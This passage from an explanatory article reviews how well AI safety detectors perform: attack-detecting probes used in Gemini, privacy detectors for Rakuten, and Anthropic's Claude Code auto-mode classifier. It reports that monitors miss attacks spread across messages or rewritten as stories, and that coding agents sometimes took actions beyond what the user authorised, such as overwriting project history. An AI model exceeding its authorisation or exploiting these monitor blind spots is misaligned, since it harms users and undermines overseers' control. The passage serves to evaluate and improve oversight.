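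Despite its better design, the selected probe still made errors under the other shifts, missing about a quarter of attacks spread over several messages and more than two-fifths of those rewritten as stories. The multi-message tests were synthetic, so the miss rate for real attacks could differ. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, though the difference was within the wide margins of error. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

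Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes detectors for names, addresses and other personal details in English and Japanese messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Privacy ruled out training on real messages, so the researchers trained several detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, lost less accuracy on real messages than probes that used the activations directly. A small model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on the measure. All these detectors had done well on synthetic messages, so a developer who can't train on real data still needs some for testing.

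### When the real examples are also selected

Real test cases can have selective labels too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions so that users don't have to approve each one. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The difference between these two miss rates can't be attributed to synthetic data alone, because the two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour.

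The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

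In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that automatic approval had become the default on several plans. The company had found it at least as safe as manual approval on every measure it tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. But as fewer people approve actions by hand, there will be fewer refusals to use as labels. Reviewers could replace some of those labels by checking a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, which would also include cases users wouldn't have noticed.
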